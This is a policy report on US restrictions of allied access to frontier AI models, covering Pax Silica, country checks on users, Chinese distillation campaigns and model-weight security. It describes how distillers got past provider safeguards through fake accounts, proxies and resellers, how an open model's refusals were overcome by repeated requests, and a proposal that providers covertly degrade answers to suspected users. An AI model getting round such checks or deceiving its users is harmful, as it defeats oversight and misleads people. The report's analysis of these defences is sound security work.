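The June ban strengthened demands for European models. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said during the G7 summit that Europe needed to catch up on technology. In the European Parliament, Aura Salla, a former Meta executive, objected to relying on access that could be "switched off overnight by a foreign government". She wanted Europe to build its own frontier AI and give its own technology companies priority in the use of its data and market.

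Shortly before the ban, the Commission announced a plan to reduce reliance on American cloud services, chips and models. GMF notes that the EU's new long-term budget also puts more money into technology. The German defence company Helsing and the French AI developer Mistral have formed an alliance on military AI.

Some governments are already replacing American suppliers. In June France's domestic intelligence agency said it would drop the data-analysis company Palantir for a French firm, ChapsVision, and its German counterpart has also changed suppliers. Replacing data-analysis software is a much smaller task than replacing a frontier model.

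GMF considers full independence neither achievable nor practical. It expects European governments to move national security data to home-grown systems while businesses keep using American ones. That would protect the most sensitive work from a foreign shutdown but leave banks and hospitals as exposed as they were in June. If the European models were worse at finding software flaws, security agencies would also be defending their networks with weaker tools than an attacker might have.

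The Chicago Policy Review recommends a similar mixture, in which Europe would negotiate enforceable rights to American models while rebuilding its own capacity wherever losing access would be intolerable. The rebuilding would cover electricity supply, public computing power and secure data infrastructure.

American policy also has conflicting aims, promoting AI exports while restricting access to some models. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) predicts that the programme, which promotes sales of complete American AI packages, will influence both European sovereignty efforts and the debate over access to models. A foreign ministry is less likely to buy such a package after seeing Washington cut off access to part of one.

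European governments disagree about how closely to work with Washington. The main American forum is Pax Silica, which the State Department started in December 2025 to strengthen the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips. France has called it an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited in Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026). Tao's article appeared in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in stressing such divisions. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU anyway on 25 June, while Fable 5 was still switched off (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The Commission described the declaration as a political statement with no legal force.

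### Allies outside Europe

Japan and South Korea have more to bargain with than most of Europe because the AI industry depends on their chips and equipment. Taiwan and the Netherlands also have leverage, through Taiwan's chip factories and the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML. The Chicago Policy Review points out that this leverage is limited, because the more the United States depends on a foreign supplier, the more pressure it faces to build a replacement at home.

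Japan's main complaint about consultation concerns hardware. American lawmakers angered the Japanese and Dutch governments by introducing a bill to extend US export restrictions on the two countries' chipmaking machines. CSIS researchers Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter, quoted by CEPA, explain that allied governments are wary of controls that Congress imposes instead of negotiating. A country that limits its own exports at American request has a strong claim to a say in access to the models those exports help build.

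India was not an original member of Pax Silica, but it signed on the last day of its AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, found it surprising how quickly India joined. The AI Diffusion Rule had put India in the middle group a year earlier.

Australia and Canada belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group that also includes Britain, New Zealand and the United States. The group issued a rare warning about AI cyber threats before the Ankara summit. Sharing intelligence about the threat did not give the two countries access to the models. Australia had waited two months for Mythos Preview, and the June ban applied to both Canadians and Australians. Canada is also missing from Pax Silica, which by June 2026 had 24 member countries, plus the EU and Taiwan. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists Canada's absence among the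 criticisms of the initiative.

### Proposals for a joint regime

GMF proposes a transatlantic working group on frontier AI, where governments could settle disputes over export controls before the disputes cause damage. In their trade deal, the US and EU promised to pursue an agreement to recognise each other's cybersecurity rules, and the group would build on that agreement.

GMF reports that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly asked leaders at the G7 lunch to form a US-led international coalition with binding rules and safety standards for frontier AI.

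The Chicago Policy Review proposes that Washington and its allies exchange guarantees. The terms would separate hosted access from transfers of model weights and state when a security concern can change a commercial release.

| Proposal | What allies would get | What allies would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Transatlantic working group** | A regular forum for disputes over access | Agree on cybersecurity recognition and send regulators to the talks |
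| **US-led coalition** | Structured access to advanced models | Accept binding safety rules, keep chips from adversaries, and cooperate against cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence threats |
| **Reciprocal guarantees** | Known criteria and protection from sudden withdrawal | Meet common security standards, report incidents, control who uses the models and limit onward transfers |

The working group would be the least demanding option for allies, but also the least useful. Lutnick's June letter took effect the day it arrived, so the group would have helped only if the Commerce Department had promised to consult it first. The group would also leave out Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada. GMF sees it as a step towards a wider coalition of countries that control essential parts of the AI industry. GMF argues that the existing international export control groups are unsuitable because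 they have too many members, decide by consensus and update their lists slowly.

The coalition would require the biggest changes, including from the United States, which has kept its testing process for frontier models voluntary. The companies also had a commercial interest in stable rules, because one of them had just lost its foreign customers overnight. Li (2026) observes in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* that the companies want global rules while American strategic interests increasingly shape them. Under American leadership, allies might give up control over their chip exports without gaining much influence over access to models.

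Reciprocal guarantees come closest to what allies have asked for. The Chicago Policy Review calls for withdrawal of access to be an emergency safeguard rather than a routine means of pressure, so the agreement would have to settle who decides what counts as an emergency. In June Lutnick cited a national security risk without publishing evidence, and he could have done the same under a loosely worded guarantee. Requiring him to give allied governments his reasons within a few days would be harder to evade. The agreement would also need the companies' cooperation, since they can close a customer's account under their own terms regardless of what governments have promised each other.

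### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, which extends Pax Silica. *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026) lists the partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Some accounts count eight partners because they follow a Financial Times list that omits Singapore, as summarised in *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (InternetUA, 2026).

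The signatories agreed on a common way to identify the technologies and infrastructure that AI supply chains need, and promised to work together to protect them. Their definition of sensitive technology covers goods, materials, software and knowledge that could give hostile actors a significant military or intelligence advantage. They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security.

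In the State Department's account of the declaration, the governments stressed mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies, which could include frontier models. The account mentions no right for signatories to use American models, and the governments set no criteria, notice period or means of appeal. Pax Silica's founding declaration, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, has a clause on trusted partners' access to the "full stack" of AI technology, but it is not binding either.

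Model weights could fit the definition of sensitive technology, since a thief could use them for military or intelligence work. On that reading, the allies agreed to guard any weights they hold without getting a U.S. commitment to let them hold any. The signatories have no joint list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) adds that they did not settle how to carry out their commitments. The State Department's spending plans for Pax Silica so far cover minerals, manufacturing, chip supply and a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama.

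EU governments had raised objections days before the signing. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) lists vague definitions, a dispute over the term "superintelligence" and risks to Europe's freedom to regulate. Vague definitions matter more for software and knowledge, because a European company could not easily tell which of its products its government had promised to protect. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who convened the signing, still expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the Commission to sign within days.

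The signatories do not match the favoured group of 2025 or the G7:

| Government | Group under the 2025 rule | G7 member | Signed on 15 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | Favoured | Yes | Yes |
| **Japan** | Favoured | Yes | Yes |
| **Germany** | Favoured | Yes | No, but expected to follow |
| **France** | Favoured | Yes | No |
| **Canada** | Favoured | Yes | No |
| **Australia** | Favoured | No | Yes |
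| **South Korea** | Favoured | No | Yes |
| **Poland** | Middle | No | No |
| **India** | Middle | No | Yes |
| **Israel** | Middle | No | Yes |
| **Qatar** | Middle | No | Yes |

Five of the nine partners, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, were in the middle group in 2025. Washington seems to have looked for countries that could contribute minerals, money, factories or ports. That is a sensible way to build a supply chain but a poor guide to which countries can be trusted with a model. If officials based model access on the list of November signatories, Qatar would rank ahead of Canada.

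## Whether hosted access can be limited by country

A list of trusted countries is useful for hosted models only if the provider can tell which country each user belongs to. AI companies already sort users by country, mainly to keep out China, Russia and other places where they do not sell. Their checks work reasonably well on people who tell the truth, but in 2026 Chinese AI developers reached Anthropic's models through tens of thousands of false accounts, some of which appeared to be in allied countries.

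### What a provider can check

A request's network address usually indicates the country of the machine that sent it. That machine may be relaying traffic for someone elsewhere, so the address is weak evidence of where a user is if they want to hide their location. OpenAI publishes a list of countries where it supports its API, which does not include China, and may block accounts that use the API or offer it to others outside those countries. Anthropic also limits its services to certain countries, and according to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*, new users need a phone number from a supported location. The number shows where it was issued, which may not be where its owner lives.

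**Payment country.** A card shows the country of the bank that issued it, but not where the user is. A company in Munich can pay for staff in Mumbai, and fraudsters use stolen cards. Payment records are more useful for linking accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists shared payment methods among the signs that connected a group of accounts to the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

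**Company registration and ownership.** A registration number shows that a company exists and where it is incorporated. When OpenAI verifies an organisation, it can ask for a tax or registration number and official documents, and may compare them with government records. However, these records may not show who controls the company.

Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred any business more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever the business operates (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). It said that Chinese companies had kept using its services through subsidiaries abroad, and that Chinese law could compel them to share data or help the intelligence services. It did not explain how it calculates ownership through a chain of companies. If a Chinese firm owns 60 per cent of a Dutch company that owns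 60 per cent of a Singaporean one, its share of the Singaporean company is 36 per cent, yet it controls both. Anthropic's broader wording about control from a restricted country seems to cover this case, provided that Anthropic can discover the chain.

**Identity documents.** A passport and a matching photograph are the best evidence of nationality. Anthropic's *Identity verification* describes checks on individuals that require a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. According to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*, the company began these checks in April 2026 for some consumer accounts and does not apply them to business or API customers. Applicants to Anthropic's programme for advanced security work must also prove their identity. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* describes similar occasional requests.

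Even these documents do not match the categories in US export law. A driving licence generally does not establish nationality, and a British passport does not show whether its holder has a green card and is therefore outside the deemed export rule. A check at sign-up also cannot show who uses the account a month later.

A provider can track over time how much an account asks, when, and about what, and whether other accounts behave similarly. This can reveal that hundreds of supposedly separate customers are one organisation, but it will not reveal nationality, because Canadian and American engineers send much the same prompts.

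### Three users under three rules

The evidence a provider needs depends on the rule. The table applies three rules to each of three users. The rules are OpenAI's list of supported countries, the June 2026 ban on foreign nationals, and Anthropic's ownership rule.

| User | Location: OpenAI's list | Nationality: the June ban | Headquarters: Anthropic's ownership rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Canadian engineer on a visa at a US firm in Seattle** | Admitted | Refused | Admitted |
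| **American using a German employer's account in Berlin** | Admitted | Unclear | Admitted |
| **Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company** | Admitted | Refused | Refused |

It is unclear whether an American using a German company's account would be allowed access, because the user is American but US export rules treat a company incorporated in Germany as foreign. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, so officials never had to say whether the user's or the account holder's status counted.

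These rules also differ in the countries they allow, since the June ban allowed only Americans. If all three allowed only the United States, the Canadian would pass the location and headquarters tests but fail the nationality test. The American in Berlin would fail the location and headquarters tests but pass the nationality test, at least as an individual. If the Canadian moved to the firm's Toronto office, they would fail the location test but still pass the headquarters test, because their employer would still be American.

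Only the ownership rule would refuse the Singapore subsidiary and admit the other two users, as someone worried mainly about China would want. Barring Chinese nationals instead would work poorly, because it would admit the subsidiary's Singaporean staff and refuse a Chinese engineer at the Seattle firm. The Financial Times, cited by The Decoder, found that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore serve to obtain American technology.

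Restricting access based on who owns a company fails when the owner is hidden. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a shell company that the Chinese developer MiniMax set up to resell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The shell company had no obvious link to MiniMax and offered no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own.

### Why the June rule could not work overnight

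The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, and it later changed its privacy policy so that it could collect that information.

Asking every subscriber for a passport would have taken far longer than 90 minutes. If an automated check had wrongly failed 1 per cent of 100 million people, a million would have needed another attempt or a human reviewer. Anthropic would still not have known the nationality of people who used its models through an employer. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for tools that move automatically to the newest model, for fallback settings that could still call a suspended one, and for other providers that continued to pass requests on. Each company would then have had to work out which of its employees and contractors were foreign.

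The penalties also pushed Anthropic towards a complete shutdown. Admitting even one Canadian by mistake could have broken the order, and Anthropic could avoid that risk without breaking any export rule by refusing all users, including millions of Americans.

A nationality rule would be more practical with several months' notice. American employers that handle controlled technology already have to know which staff are foreign nationals, and a provider could require business customers to certify their users. The provider would then depend on thousands of companies to keep accurate lists. Officials avoided this problem on 26 June by approving organisations together with their foreign staff.

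### Access through other companies

Suppose a hospital in Lisbon buys scheduling software from an Irish company, which gets Claude through Amazon's cloud. The Irish company knows it is serving the hospital, and Amazon knows it is serving the Irish company, but Anthropic may see only a stream of requests from one software product. Anthropic can forbid its customers to serve certain countries, but the Irish company has to enforce that.

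The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA described the same problem in a joint advisory on 8 September 2026. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) reports that Chinese developers went through the American companies' own APIs, cloud providers, and aggregators, which sell many companies' models through one connection. Some of these intermediaries remove data identifying the original user, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Unofficial resellers also serve people in countries where the American companies do not sell.

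A case that began in May 2026 shows how little a developer may know about the final user. One of Anthropic's safety classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in regions where the company offers no service. The check on location had not stopped the platform, which sent its traffic through American infrastructure and used a service under which Anthropic kept no record of the prompts.

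Some users did not know they were reaching an American model. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and shown them the answers as if its Kimi model had written them. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, sent surveillance data about a single person. DeepSeek did the same with requests from an IT operator who was working with data from a Russian defence agency. Identity checks on Moonshot's or DeepSeek's accounts would not have identified these people.

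### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Distillation is the best-documented way around country limits, because Anthropic has published details of the campaigns it found. Anthropic doesn't sell to China, so the Chinese developers behind these campaigns must have got past its checks or bought model outputs from someone who had.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic later told US senators that Alibaba had run a larger campaign, with about 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges. Lawfare dates that campaign from 22 April to 5 June.

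By September Anthropic had linked further activity to seven developers. It counted 151 million exchanges by Alibaba and 23 million by Moonshot between May and July, 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days, 3.4 million by Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) in 17 days, and 400,000 by Xiaomi in 20 days. The other two were SenseTime, which had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax, which had its reselling business. The five counts total about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total, although the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at finding such traffic.

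#### How Anthropic found them

Many of the accounts would have looked ordinary on their own. The figures in the letter to senators average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily send. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day from each. A per-account limit low enough to stop that would also have blocked many real customers.

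Anthropic therefore looked for links between accounts. It compared network addresses, technical data attached to requests, and the timing of traffic. It also saw nearly identical prompts arrive tens of thousands of times, concentrated on a few valuable abilities such as coding and reasoning. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees, and Anthropic traced some to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Other companies had seen the same groups on their own systems, which supported some of the findings.

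Anthropic has a commercial interest in accusing its rivals of copying, but the three US agencies made similar accusations. They named six companies and said the campaigns had also targeted models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and the companies did not respond.

How much the copying helped is more disputed. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, a US official says Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers say it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

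The number of exchanges with a model is a poor guide to how much a developer gains from them. Reuters also describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. A single account could collect that many answers without attracting attention. Monitoring is therefore better at stopping a developer from copying many abilities than at stopping a small team from copying one.

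### Allies as a route to China

Most of the 5,380 accounts in Moonshot's network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. This is weak evidence that some partners need closer control than others, because the accounts were fraudulent and a Japanese network address may mean only that the traffic passed through a machine in Japan. Anthropic did not accuse any Japanese company or official of taking part.

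Users also often routed their connections through the United States. Several of the biology researchers whom Anthropic investigated used American servers to connect from unsupported regions. If officials lowered the rating of every country where false accounts seemed to be, they would have to lower the rating of the United States too.

Giving Japan a lower tier would probably have moved the traffic elsewhere. When Anthropic banned one group of about 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to another group, and the US agencies found that operators moved automatically to a new route when they lost one. Each change of country might take operators some time and money, but Japanese customers would have lower-tier access permanently.

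Allied governments can help more when a real company or crime is within their jurisdiction. Singapore can require a subsidiary to name its owners, and Japan can prosecute card fraud or make resellers identify their customers. Washington could reasonably ask both countries for this help. Providers could also ask for more proof when a new account opens in a place where many false accounts appear to be located. Neither measure requires providers to give an established Japanese bank a worse model.

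Anthropic also found that resellers used login keys stolen from legitimate businesses, so a customer's security matters even when its country and owners raise no concerns.

The published cases contain little about allied organisations that had passed strict vetting. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Vetting may have kept distillers out, but they may also have preferred easier targets, or Anthropic may have missed a careful attempt.

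### Monitoring compared with a one-time licence

A provider can cut off a customer's access to a hosted model at any time, so it needs less certainty about a new customer than an official needs when licensing chips or weights, which the buyer keeps.

This advantage is greatest with customers that have a reputation and a legal identity. A German bank that loses its account can't easily return under a new identity. The biology platform was back within days of Anthropic's ban in May, and within weeks its operator was using subscriptions under new identities. One reseller network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so losing any one of them mattered little. Revocation is therefore a strong threat to the allies' banks and ministries but a much weaker one to the covert users the country limits are meant to stop.

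Monitoring still made the work harder. Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity but gave up when the model's safeguards got in the way. It then turned to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards. A strict rule at one company may therefore send users to another, and the same would happen if only some American developers enforced a country limit.

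Better safeguards against distillation may also have contributed to a delay in GLM-5.5, Zhipu's next flagship model, which the company had planned to release in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Zhipu who gave this explanation. This is one anonymous account, and Zhipu still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month.

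Monitoring can harm honest customers beyond the loss of confidentiality. The US agencies suggested that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way to know. An allied hospital or security agency could act on those answers.

In trusted access programmes, the provider already approves an organisation and then monitors it. This is feasible for a few thousand companies using less restricted models. For a public model with hundreds of millions of users, the initial approval would have to be so light that most protection would come from monitoring.

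### Evidence that would settle the question

Providers already hold much of the evidence that could show whether allies need different tiers. They could publish the number of accounts they closed for hiding their country, listing each account's apparent location and, where investigators had established it, the operator's real location. The figures would have to be rates. For example, 500 false accounts among 5 million Japanese customers would be 0.01 per cent, while 200 among 200,000 Portuguese customers would be 0.1 per cent, ten times as high. Such a difference would be a reason to rank countries only if it came from false accounts run locally rather than from borrowed network addresses.

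It would be useful to know how often vetted organisations in each country passed their access to others, lost a login or hid an owner. If these rates varied more between organisations than between countries, knowing an organisation's country would add little to the vetting.

Governments could also test the checks. With the providers' consent, testers in several countries could apply under false details and record how many gained access, how long they kept it and how many answers they collected before anyone noticed. The same trial should count how many genuine applicants the checks blocked. Repeating it at several companies would show whether a limit that worked at one moved users to another.

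## Whether model weights can stay within a group of allies

A provider can close a foreign customer's account overnight, but it cannot take back model weights that the customer has copied. Even one stolen copy lets the holder run the model without the provider for as long as they like.

Stealing a model's finished weights would spare a thief the expense of training it, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, a US research organisation. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief would still need computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) in 2024. They would also need to know the model's architecture, but they might be able to work that out from the weights.

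A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection carrying one gigabit per second can send it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, so sending it at the same precision would take three times as long.

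| Connection speed | 1 trillion parameters | 3 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| **10 megabits per second** | 9 days | 28 days |
| **1 gigabit per second** | 2 hours 13 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| **10 gigabits per second** | 13 minutes | 40 minutes |

RAND considers the large size of model weights an advantage for defenders, who can watch for large transfers or limit how much data leaves a building. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checks on a model's output that would make covert copying take days or years instead of minutes or hours. None of these measures stops an employee from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

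### How weights leave the United States lawfully

American developers routinely store model weights abroad. For example, running a model in a cloud company's Frankfurt data centre gives German customers faster responses and can keep their data in the EU. This puts a copy of the weights in Germany, although the customers never receive them.

Some customers need their own copy of the weights. A defence ministry cannot send prompts from an offline network to a server in Virginia, so it has to run the model on that network. Large data centres in partner countries, such as the campus planned in Abu Dhabi, give developers another reason to send weights abroad, because the computing power to run them will be there.

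Since BIS deleted its unenforced 2025 control on weights, a developer ordinarily needs no licence to send them to an ally. The Commerce Department could still stop a particular transfer with an is-informed letter, and US rules still cover the chips at the foreign site. Most other conditions come from contracts. A developer can require staff checks and audits, forbid the holder from passing the weights on, and sue if the holder breaks these terms, though winning would not recover the weights.

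#### Keeping weights encrypted while in use

Ordinary encryption protects model weights in storage and in transit. A computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, which can leave a readable copy in memory for the site's operator to take. Confidential computing is a hardware feature that decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the machine. Before the model starts, the machine sends the developer a signed report of its hardware and software. The developer's server releases the decryption key if the report matches the expected configuration.

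A developer can stop a model from running by withholding the decryption key the next time the model restarts, which is the closest it can come to recalling the weights. This does not work on a network with no outside connection, because the ministry using the model would have to hold a key itself.

The protection also depends on the hardware. RAND's list of attacks includes breaking a device's physical security and reading secrets from the signals it gives off. Both are easier for someone who owns the building, so the encryption protects better against a careless host than a hostile one.

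### RAND's five security levels

Developers and governments mostly describe the security of model weights using a scale that RAND introduced in 2024. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies. They sorted attackers into five groups by resources and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts then scored how feasible each attack was for each group.

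Each security level (SL) is the protection a system needs against one of the five groups. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* summarises them:

| Level | What the system can probably withstand |
|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs |
| **SL2** | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| **SL3** | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| **SL4** | Most standard operations by leading state-level attackers |
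| **SL5** | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those attackers |

The scale summarises expert judgement. RAND's experts largely agreed about weaker attackers but differed much more about state attackers, which matter most if the aim is to keep weights from China. RAND warns that its estimates may be too optimistic, because states probably have methods that outsiders don't know about.

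Allies would need to build special facilities to reach SL5. The proposed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites US government rules for rooms that hold classified information and for shielded enclosures.

The host country is also worth considering because, according to RAND, weights are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have used state power for cyber or physical operations on their own soil. RAND's list of attacks includes military takeover, a risk that depends far more on where a data centre is than on who runs it.

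### What developers say about their own security

Leading developers publish their security goals more readily than the level of security they have reached. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said that no company's security level was public and that some weights were still stored on researchers' own computers.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's framework, which recommends roughly SL2 for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks. According to the same passage, such models might interest well-resourced states, which SL2 is not meant to stop. For models that could automate AI research, the framework recommends SL4, but only if the whole industry adopts it.

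Anthropic says it introduced a standard called ASL-3 in May 2025, partly to protect model weights from theft. Its 2026 policy also requires protection against insiders. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the company names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry, including protection against a company's own chief executive. This is a goal for developers in general, and Anthropic has not necessarily reached it.

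Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, said in October 2026 that AI companies lack security "that would prevent an adversarial country from stealing the models", as Butcher reports. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that companies will probably build models that need SL5 security before they can provide it.

Two mistakes by Anthropic in March 2026 give the critics some support. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes how a misconfigured system revealed Mythos Preview early, and how the company then accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. No weights leaked, but neither exposure required a skilled attacker.

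A lack of known thefts would not show that model weights had stayed among the allies. RAND's national security interviewees said that most operations they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

If Irving is right, withholding weights from allies would leave the main target, the developers' own American sites, vulnerable to a determined state. Sending copies abroad would still add risk, especially where the foreign site is less secure than the developer's.

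### What open-weight releases do to a country list

Restricting access by country does not work for weights that anyone may download. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026, and Amazon published those of its Ergo model on 1 December. Users in Warsaw, Beijing or Tehran can obtain both, though they need a lot of hardware to run them. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need at least eleven chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each. Limits on chips can therefore still slow a country that can download the weights freely.

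Refusals built into an open model are a weak substitute for control over its users. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, and the testers repeated their requests until it complied.

A list of trusted countries can therefore protect only the abilities that closed models have and open ones still lack.

#### How far open models are behind

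On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed one, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on one scale, and measured each open model's lag from the date a public closed model first matched its score. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

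The figure grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out. Other organisations, using different tests, found larger gaps:

| Who measured it | When | What they tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raschka** | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| **Epoch AI** | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
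| **UK AISI** | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| **Epoch AI** | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| **CAISI** | Spring 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 only | 8 months |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the research group's figures, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives the American government's. CAISI's figure is not directly comparable with the others because it covers one model, which was only briefly the strongest open one. On UK AISI's shorter hacking tasks, the same model was only five months behind.

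All these comparisons use models that developers have made available, at least to testers, and a company may have stronger models in private. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an unreleased Anthropic model that scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5.

### Whether a list is pointless once the gap closes

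The argument against restricting weights to a list of allies is that nobody needs to steal a closed model if they can download an open one that is as capable. BIS accepted this argument in 2025, when it designed its control on weights to loosen as open models improved. If open models matched closed ones in every dangerous ability, guarding the closed weights would protect the developer's business but add little to national security.

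The gap had not closed by December 2026, and it was widest in cybersecurity, the ability that prompted the June ban. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes tested Kimi K3, the best open model of July, on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. Kimi K3 never built an attack that could run any code the attacker chose, while the strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. That would fit Zhipu's failure to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity, since a developer cannot copy abilities from answers it never receives.

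Open models can already do serious damage, however. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. In October, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Restricting American weights would not prevent such attacks.

Theft could also close the gap at once if someone published the stolen weights of a leading closed model. Everyone would then have its abilities months before open developers could have matched them. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, thought that stolen weights might give an attacker years of advantage. Strong open models are now so close behind that the advantage is probably months, as long as developers keep publishing them. If open models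 trail by about six months in cybersecurity, a thief who takes a closed model three months after its release gains about three months.

Officials could restrict a model's weights while it has dangerous abilities that no open model matches, then lift the restriction once an open model matches them. They should measure those abilities directly, because an open model could match a closed one on a general capability index and still be much worse at writing cyberattacks.

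A narrowing gap also strengthens the case for giving allies hosted access quickly. UK AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare before attackers get similar abilities. If the gap is about six months, an ally that waits three months for hosted access loses half that time. Allies can prepare with hosted access, without holding the weights.

### Terms for placing weights in an allied country

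The main choice in placing weights abroad is who controls the machines and the key:

| Arrangement | Who is best placed to copy the weights | What the developer can stop later |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer's own data centre in the allied country** | The developer's staff, or intruders | All use |
| **Encrypted copy in a partner's data centre, with the key in the United States** | A partner that can break the hardware's protection | The next restart |
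| **Copy on an allied government's offline network** | The network's administrators | Updates |
| **Copy given to an allied company** | The company, its contractors or intruders | Updates and support |

Keeping the weights in the developer's own data centre is the least risky of the four options and is enough for most customers, since a hospital or bank rarely needs a copy of the weights. The encrypted copy suits a country that wants the model to run in a local company's building, if its government accepts that an American company could switch it off. Many allies hoped to escape that dependence.

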